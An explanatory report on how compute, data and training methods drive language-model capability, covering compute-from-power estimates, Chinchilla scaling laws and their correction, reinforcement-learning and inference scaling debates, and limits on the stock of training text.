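# Compute, data and methods as drivers of AI capability, and data-centre power as a measure of progress

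## How gigawatts, compute, data and methods are connected

Artificial intelligence (AI) products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and then produce text. These models have improved because developers use more compute, better data and better methods. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Methods are the model designs, training algorithms and techniques for using a trained model. Companies now often state their compute in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, and some observers use those figures to judge the pace of AI progress.

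Compute is the easiest of the three drivers to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs and results, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 (2023) with 2.1 × 10^25 calculations and that xAI trained Grok 4 (2025) with about 5 × 10^26, about 24 times as many. The institute also combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scores 126 and Grok 4 scores 147. Data and methods also changed in those two years, so the extra compute explains only part of the gain.

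One example of the effect of data is OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, it matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks at nearly one ninetieth of the size because its developers pruned the training text, removed duplicates and selected carefully. That claim is generous for at least one test, the competition mathematics problems of AIME 2025, where the chapter's own chart puts OLMo 3 at 78.1% and every other model it compares above 91%.

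GPT-5 may illustrate how methods contribute to capability. Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with less than a seventh of Grok 4's compute, yet its ECI is 150. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some observers suspect Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had made. The comparison is suggestive at best, because both compute figures are rough and the two models' ECI ranges overlap.

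### Training and running a model

A language model is essentially a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Text enters the formula as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the training algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to bring the prediction closer to the real token. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference means running the trained model to answer a user. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference, because the model has to generate each attempt.

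For pre-training, a short formula gives the compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the institute fills in its database, states it for language models as

Training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, each read once, therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. Under this formula, a developer who adds tokens must shrink the model to keep total compute constant.

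### Rates and amounts

Confusion about AI and electricity often comes from mixing up units of power and energy. A watt measures power, the rate at which equipment uses energy. A watt-hour measures energy, the amount a one-watt load uses in an hour. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours of energy, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. Ostrovsky also estimates that all the world's AI computing together draws tens of gigawatts of power, about as much as New York State at its peak.

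Dividing a year's energy by the 8,760 hours in a year gives average power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* uses this method to convert Seattle's annual use of about 9 million megawatt-hours to roughly 1 gigawatt (GW). Newspapers sometimes report energy use in gigawatts, which are a unit of power. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in The New York Times in August 2026 that data centres "consumed 64 gigawatts of electricity" in the previous year. If 64 GW was their average power, the data centres used about 560 terawatt-hours that year.

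Computation also has a total and a rate. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the total arithmetic performed, and FLOP/s measures how fast hardware performs it. Epoch AI's data-centre guide illustrates the difference with a 2024 iPad Pro, whose AI processor performs about 38 trillion operations per second. Grok 4's training took around 5 × 10^26 operations, so the iPad would need some 400,000 years to complete it, even if its memory could hold the model. A data centre's size is given as a rate, in FLOP/s or watts, so calculating the total compute used to train a model requires at least knowing how long the training ran.

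### From power to training compute

When a developer names its chips, outsiders can estimate training compute without knowing the model's size. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues wrote the calculation as training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation, where utilisation is the share of the hardware's peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI's estimation guide applies it to iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's 2020 image model ImageGPT. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many chips. The V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s, and the guide assumes 30% utilisation:

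2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

To start from electricity, replace the chips with the power that feeds them. The number of chips times the peak speed of each equals the power of the computing equipment times its peak speed per watt. One further term is necessary, because a company rarely gives all its machines to one model. The result is the first of two identities that link gigawatts to AI capability:

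Training compute = IT power × peak FLOP/s per watt × utilisation × training time × share of capacity used

The units cancel to leave FLOP, and each of the five terms can change without the others:

- IT power, the part of a site's electricity that reaches its computing equipment, grows as companies install more machines, and is always smaller than facility power, which also covers cooling and electrical losses.
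- Peak FLOP/s per watt rises with each generation of chips and depends on how many digits of precision the calculation keeps.
- Utilisation is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, according to Epoch AI's estimation guide, because chips wait for memory and for one another.
- Training time runs from days to months, at the developer's choice.
- The share of capacity used depends on how much a company sets aside for serving customers, for experiments and for other models.

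Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. A forecaster who assumed a fixed amount of computing per watt would have underestimated computing capacity by a growing margin.

The last term is probably the hardest for an outsider to determine. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). In Ostrovsky's charts, final training runs account for less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and experiments and unreleased models account for most of the rest.

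Suppose two companies each have 1 GW of IT power and identical chips. One trains a new model on a tenth of its machines for three months, and the other trains one on half of its machines for six months. At equal utilisation, the second model receives ten times as much training compute, although both companies would announce the same number of gigawatts.

History shows the same gap between capacity and training. Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute of leading models since 2018, which came to about 4.2 times a year. The number of chips per run grew 1.69 times a year, the speed of each chip 1.41 times and the length of the run 1.53 times. Going by the logarithms of these rates, longer runs account for about a third of the growth, and a longer run adds nothing to a company's power capacity. (Utilisation rose too, by perhaps 1.1 times a year, but that figure rests on 22 models.)

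### From training compute to effective compute

The first identity ends with a quantity of arithmetic. How capable a model that arithmetic buys depends on the methods and the data, and the second identity folds both into one multiplier:

Effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency is the compute a capability required in a base year divided by the compute it requires in a given year. As a hypothetical example, if a developer in 2026 needs a third of the compute that the same capability required in 2024, its software efficiency is 3 relative to 2024, and a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. Analysts call the yearly fall in the compute required for a fixed capability "software progress".

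Training compute depends on every term in the first identity. Software efficiency depends on the base year and the capability chosen for the comparison. If some innovations help more in large runs than in small ones, it also depends on the size of the run, and a single multiplier in the formula can no longer describe how much the new methods help.

Data affects both training compute, which rises with the number of tokens (6 × parameters × tokens), and software efficiency, which rises when the tokens are cleaner. Methods also depend on compute, because developers find better methods largely by running experiments, which use chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the companies use a lot of their total compute to find out which training recipes work best. So when a company doubles its data centres and its next model improves, part of the improvement that an analyst attributes to methods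 may be due to the extra machines.

### Why outsiders turned to power

These quantities can mostly no longer be obtained directly. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Both methods of estimating training compute rely on these figures. Epoch AI's table of models gives no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all closed models released in 2026. It gives a figure for GPT-5, released in August 2025, but labels it "speculative", which Epoch AI defines as meaning that the true value could plausibly be 31 times higher or lower.

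Buildings are easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts identify AI data centres in satellite images by the cooling units around or on top of the halls, the rows of backup generators and the electrical substation. They count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and use that to estimate the power of the equipment inside. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document. Backup diesel generators also need air-quality permits, and the applications often list the number and size of the generators planned for a site.

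The method can fail. It once gave an estimate of 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for the building's size, because the analysts had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Even so, Epoch AI judges that 80% of its IT-power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, compared with a factor of 31 for GPT-5's training compute. Even allowing for the different confidence levels, that difference is a strong reason to look at power. Other groups have drawn the same conclusion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its clients a model that also relies on satellite images. The images cannot show who uses the machines, since AI companies rent much of their capacity and often keep the arrangement for a given site secret.

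Companies now report their compute in gigawatts too. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* on 18 January that the company's compute had grown from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, and that revenue had followed the same curve. She did not specify whether she meant facility power or IT power. SpaceX, which owns xAI, reported 1.7 GW of "nameplate compute capacity" at 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. On 18 November its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 GW from SpaceX. He was describing possible demand, not a signed contract. Capacity is a sensible measure of a business for the investors and suppliers these announcements are meant for, but it is not necessarily a measure of the models.

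### The two questions, and what "general AI" means

The debate about these figures involves two disputes. The first is whether recent gains came mainly from more compute, better data or better methods, and whether the same driver will continue to matter most. The second is whether power capacity measures progress well enough to compare companies or to predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

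Forecasters do not agree on what would count as general AI. For its question on the first general AI system, the forecasting site Metaculus requires a single system to pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a human, score highly on a broad set of exam questions and on programming problems, and have the robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions. In their surveys of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which they define as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

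The choice of definition affects what we could infer about the date from a power figure. One expensive demonstration would meet the Metaculus definition, so the relevant quantity is the compute behind a single model. The survey definition includes cost, so meeting it depends on both the model's capability and the cost of running it after training.

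## What more compute buys

A forecaster who uses a company's compute to predict when general AI will arrive needs to know how much a model improves with more compute. For pre-training, researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws, which link a model's error to its size, data and training compute. The gains from using more compute for reinforcement learning and inference are less certain.

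The error in these formulas is the loss. At every position in a text, a language model gives each possible next token a probability. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the right token typically had a probability of about 14% (e^−2). Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because people can continue a sentence in more than one way.

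### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, so each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by the same factor. Some trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to put most of any extra compute into model size, using 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens for a compute budget ten times larger.

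OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) drew on more than 400 models trained at DeepMind and concluded that, as compute increases, model size and training data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should make each about 3.2 times as large.

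They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it on a schedule during a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all its models, so it measured shorter runs partway through a long schedule. Loss at that point is higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there. This made training on more data look less useful than it was, so the fit favoured larger models too heavily. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

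To test their own advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. It outperformed Gopher on most tests. They summarised their runs in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. A/N^a is the extra loss from a model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

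The compute budget C limits N and D together through the approximation C = 6ND, the pre-training formula from the previous section. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in six models, and each full count was within about 10% of 6ND. The guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* lists cases where the approximation fails. On very long texts, most of the compute goes to relating tokens to one another, and 6ND is too low. Developers who recompute intermediate results to save memory use closer to 8ND. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N should include only those parameters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token.

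### A worked example

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The published constants give a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times the compute, and parameters and tokens increased by the same factor, the model would have 221 billion parameters and train on 4.4 trillion tokens, and the loss would fall to about 1.86.

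Those constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data for 240 of the original runs from a figure that showed each run's loss by colour, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. One cause was that the data exponent, 0.2849, had been rounded to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other was that the fitting program stopped too early because Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which the team confirmed. The original paper's confidence intervals were a warning sign, because intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs.

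| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| Size term, 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |

The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. Because the floor, E, is higher, unlimited compute could lower the loss by only 0.16 after a run of Chinchilla's size, compared with 0.25 under the published constants. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of what remains above the floor. The first tenfold increase after Chinchilla lowers the loss by 0.053 and the second by 0.035, so the second takes ten times as much additional compute for two-thirds of the gain.

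The advice on how to divide compute between parameters and training data still holds after the correction. At Chinchilla's scale, the corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the 20 used to train Chinchilla, while the faulty constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio hardly changes with compute as long as the two exponents are nearly equal.

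Predicting the loss of a much larger model is harder. The biggest budget in DeepMind's fixed-compute experiments was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took roughly 170,000 times as much. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula is poor at predicting the loss of larger runs from smaller ones, and that its errors grow with the gap in compute. The example above is therefore better evidence for diminishing returns than for the loss of any current model.

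Developers also have reasons to depart from the best ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget, and that many developers train small models for longer because they are cheap to run. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for a model a quarter of Chinchilla's size trained on four times the tokens, which takes the same training compute. That is only 0.02 worse than for Chinchilla, and the smaller model would need about a quarter of the compute to generate each token. Two models with equal training compute can therefore have different losses because one developer gave more weight to running costs.

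### From loss to test scores

Few users care about loss itself, and it is only loosely related to performance on tasks. With the corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, yet Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher. The gain varied widely between subjects. The score rose from 49.4% to 67.2% in conceptual physics, stayed at 41.1% in machine learning, and fell from 37% to 32% in college mathematics. Some of these subjects have only about a hundred questions, so differences of a few points may be noise.

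A small fall in loss can produce a large gain in score when a task has many steps and one mistake spoils the answer. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves about 8% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time solves about 36%. Going from 70% to 80% per step is a bigger improvement, but both models would score practically zero. Gains can also be negligible when the model already gets nearly every question on a test right, or when most of the fall in loss comes from text unrelated to the test.

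For current models, outsiders mostly have to rely on broad comparisons. Grok 4 used 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4 and scored 21 points higher on the ECI, which would be about 15 points per tenfold increase if compute accounted for the whole gain. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with much less compute, which is one reason not to treat that figure as a law.

### Compute for reinforcement learning

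In reinforcement learning the quantity that researchers track is already a score, the share of problems the model solves, so they can skip the step from loss to tasks. A score cannot exceed 100%, however, and a power law fits it badly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

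C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that yields half the possible gain, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. With k = 2, close to the value measured for the paper's best recipe, a run with twice C_mid achieves 80% of the possible gain, and one with four times C_mid achieves 94%. Beyond that, more compute adds very little unless the developer also raises the maximum possible gain.

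The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems with checkable answers. In the largest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued the run to 100,000. The pass rate on held-out problems closely followed the prediction.

Different recipes had different ceilings. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain that no amount of extra compute would have brought under the old recipe. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, surpassed the small one using a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute, so money spent on pre-training a bigger model can make later training much more productive. (Once the team had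 combined its best choices, though, undoing any single one mostly affected efficiency and hardly moved the ceiling.)

A correct forecast over a doubling of compute, on problems from the same collection, is a modest success. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions over increases in compute of up to a hundredfold, but for agents that play the computer games Starpilot and Craftax. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that, for language models, how well early results predict later ones depends on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

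### Ord's argument and the replies

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How well does RL scale* (2025) that reinforcement learning turns compute into capability very inefficiently. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. According to Epoch AI's account of his reading in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026), a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score on AIME problems from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. On a logarithmic scale, the second slope is about half the first. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times the compute.

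Early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute because developers started from so little. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek spent only 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as on pre-training. From that base, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by about a third. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 3.5, and the one after that by 8. Ord concludes that this form of scaling will soon become too expensive to drive much progress. He also thinks most of its benefit comes from letting models use longer chains of thought, which developers must pay for every time someone asks a question.

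Epoch AI replied that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts have few data points. It also pointed out that better methods can change the slope. In the curves of Khatri and colleagues, their own recipe climbs more than twice as steeply as GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models. Those runs were far smaller than OpenAI's, but they show that a slope measured on o1 is specific to the recipe used to train it.

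Ord had linked the poor returns to the small amount of information in each reward, because the model generates thousands of tokens and learns only whether the answer was right. A commenter called Jacob raised a mathematical objection: a constant inefficiency shifts the curve sideways without flattening it. The curve flattens only if the inefficiency grows during training.

Jacob suggested that the compute used per training step could grow if answers get longer as training goes on. Ord agreed that this was part of the explanation and estimated the effect. During the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, answers grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times the steps, so the same gain needs twice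 as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord's full claim is larger, that reinforcement learning needs three times as many tenfold increases as pre-training for the same gain. Jacob guessed 1.5 to 2 times as many, and added that developers could recover some of the loss by controlling the length of answers.

Another commenter argued that the comparison of slopes misses the main purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to raise the level at which extra inference stops helping. Cheng and colleagues later tested this directly by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the base Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the share of problems with at least one success from 34% to 51%. On mathematics, first-attempt accuracy usually rose while the share solved within 1,024 attempts fell. The commenter's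 argument therefore seems right for tasks where the base model nearly always fails, but often wrong for tasks where it already succeeds occasionally.

The same researchers looked at how the Qwen model solved 240 questions. After training, it used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers took an approach absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those approaches may have been rare before training rather than new, since 16 attempts could have missed them.

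I would be wrong to treat any of these estimates as settled.

### Compute for inference

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to let a model attempt a task many times and keep the best result. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this as a baseline for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. It measures results in Elo, the rating system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning ten times for every loss. If one entrant makes ten times as many independent attempts as another, it is ten times as likely to produce the best one. Ten times the compute therefore gains exactly 400 points, whatever the task. An agent that gains less than that from working ten times longer would do better to start over several times, provided someone can tell which attempt is best.

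A developer pays for training once but for inference with every answer. In the discussion of his essay, Ord estimated that many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI and that most would not pay much more than $10. A thousandfold increase in inference per question would then be unaffordable unless costs fell. His critic replied that models able to complete longer tasks are worth much more to their users. Ord accepted that this might be true in some industries, such as coding, but doubted that it would be true of most.

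The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Epoch AI compared two models that both solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that, in general, the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the upper rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, so costs could fall more slowly for real work.

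This weakens Ord's claim that the burden lasts for any given capability, but users who want the newest capability still pay the high initial price. Longer answers also widen the gap between a company's power capacity and its training compute.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

An older dispute about whether compute matters more than ideas underlies these disagreements. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a subject. His examples included chess and Go. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes that bigger language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because learning to predict text does not give them an adequate model of the physical world or the ability to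 plan in it. He favours new designs that learn from video and other sensory data.

The two views are compatible in principle. Sutton's lesson is about which kinds of method win in the long run, and someone could accept it while doubting that next-token prediction will win. The views conflict only if one reads Sutton as promising that today's methods need only more compute.

Some recent results favour Sutton. Khatri and colleagues found that training methods that look better with little compute can be worse with a lot, so a researcher who judges methods by small experiments may choose the wrong one. In 2026, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* reported that using its scaling laws to increase training compute achieved a new record in Craftax, a game of survival and exploration.

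Other results suggest that more compute is not enough on its own. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, training recipes had different performance ceilings, so a poor recipe can stay behind however long it runs. Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the training's effect on the range of programming problems it could solve. More compute improved performance on the tasks the developers trained for, but its effect on other tasks depended on the model and the data.

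None of this establishes LeCun's stronger claim about language models. The remedies in these studies were better recipes and different training problems for the same kind of model. Epoch AI also notes in its 2026 reply to Ord that reinforcement learning has enabled language models to perform tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference compute, including many of the long tasks that the evaluation group METR uses. This is evidence against a low fixed limit on such models, but it does not show where the gains will end. A fair test of LeCun's view would compare language models with his preferred designs at equal compute.

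## What data adds, and where it runs short

Developers can improve a model by collecting more text, selecting better text, or producing new training data, such as text from another model or practice tasks with automatic checkers. The amount of text matters most for forecasts based on compute, because a larger training run needs more tokens as well as more chips, and the supply of human-written text grows much more slowly than data-centre capacity.

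### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. The full calculation treats each of these figures as uncertain and gives a median of 510 trillion.

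Epoch AI then adjusted its estimate for quality and repetition. It judged that developers can use only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without harming the model much, but that training on the same text several times can have the same effect as having up to five times as much text. These adjustments give an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

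Training datasets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, while the stock of text probably grows by less than 10% a year. Villalobos and colleagues expected from these trends that a single training run would use the whole stock by about 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Developers who train smaller models for longer, to save on running costs, would reach the limit about a year earlier.

Other sources of human text would not delay this by much. Social-media platforms and messaging apps hold perhaps two quadrillion tokens outside the searchable web, but training on them would violate users' privacy, and even using all of them would add only about a year and a half. Paying people to write is also impractical, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

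### Repeating the same text

It is cheaper to train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested this with more than 400 models. Their largest, with 8.7 billion parameters, read 44 billion tokens four times and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted a formula for what repeated text is worth:

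effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15))]

Training on the same text four times is worth as much as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

Newer measurements give repeated text a lower value. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass is worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. In runs with about 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth on average half as much as fresh ones after about five passes, compared with 88% under the older formula. With 300 tokens per parameter, the value fell to half after about ten passes. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare, the model ended up worse than after a single pass over the same text, which cannot happen under the older formula. Their main experiments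 used models with at most 361 million parameters, so it is unclear which result better describes a frontier model.

When the amount of unique text is fixed, the best number of training passes over it depends on model size. With one billion unique tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) reports a similar pattern on mathematical text. A model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with 8, but one with 520 million did better with 8. A developer who chooses the number of passes by testing small models may therefore overtrain the large model on its scarcest data.

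Better training methods can get more out of the same text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates that randomly masking parts of the input during training helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a larger gain. It combines repetition, stronger safeguards against memorisation, and ensembles of separately trained models to match a baseline while using 5.17 times less data. That result is for 200 million tokens, a tiny dataset by current standards.

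### Why sparse models need more text

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, contains many parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model store more without using more compute per token. For a fixed amount of training compute, the best sparse model uses fewer parameters per token than the best dense one, and the saved compute goes into training on more tokens.

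Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, worked out what this could mean for a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about eight times the compute of Grok 4. Solving the pre-training formula for the number of tokens gives

tokens = √(tokens per parameter × compute / 6)

With Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the run needs √(20 × 4 × 10^27 / 6), or about 115 trillion tokens. With 240 tokens per active parameter, it needs 400 trillion. The ratio is 12 times higher, but the token count rises only by the square root of 12, about 3.5, because the model also gets smaller.

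| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Tokens needed | Passes over 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chinchilla's ratio | 20 | 5.8 trillion | 115 trillion | 3 |
| Dense, Llama 3's ratio | 40 | 4.1 trillion | 163 trillion | 4 |
| Sparse, 1 in 8 experts active | 120 | 2.4 trillion | 283 trillion | 7 |
| Sparse, 1 in 32 experts active | 240 | 1.7 trillion | 400 trillion | 10 |

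The last column uses 40 trillion tokens because Meta disclosed a dataset of that size for Llama 4 Scout in 2025. Alibaba disclosed 36 trillion for Qwen 3. Ten passes over 40 trillion tokens would be worth about 310 trillion fresh tokens by the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. The estimate falls to about 220 trillion if repeated tokens are worth half as much by then, as Chai and Xiong found for small dense models at a similar ratio.

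The ratio of 240 is Nesov's own guess, the product of two numbers. The first is the roughly 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found best for its dense Llama 3 models. The second is a factor of 6 for sparsity, his reading of a chart in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, an Apple study by Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025). Good evidence supports the direction of this adjustment. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models needed fewer active parameters at every compute budget they tried, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same at five budgets.

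The size of the adjustment is much less certain. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) calculates the best configurations for dense models and for models with 32 experts, one of them active at a time. By its figures, sparsity raises the best ratio 6.5-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 4-fold at 10^21 and only 2.4-fold at 10^22. A factor of 2.4 would cut Nesov's requirement to about 250 trillion tokens, but his run is 400,000 times larger than the largest of those budgets. If the factor kept shrinking, a sparse model would need hardly more text than a dense one. Developers may also choose even sparser models, which would push the requirement back up. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) already covers models that activate one part in 64. A requirement of 160 to 400 trillion tokens seems plausible, which is at least four times the size of the datasets disclosed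 in 2025.

A developer with 200 trillion tokens instead of the ideal 400 trillion could use the same compute to train a model with twice as many active parameters. The model would probably be only slightly worse, though more expensive to run, because loss changes slowly around the best ratio of tokens to parameters, as the Chinchilla example in the previous section showed. The shortage gets harder to avoid as compute grows. Nesov calculated that a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which he thought possible by 2028, would need 1,400 trillion tokens.

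### Better text

Text also varies in how much a model can learn from it. In one of the 2023 repetition experiments, cited in a reply to Nesov's essay, training twice on the better half of a dataset worked better than training once on all of it. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding Python code to scarce English text could double the effective number of tokens, even for tests in ordinary language.

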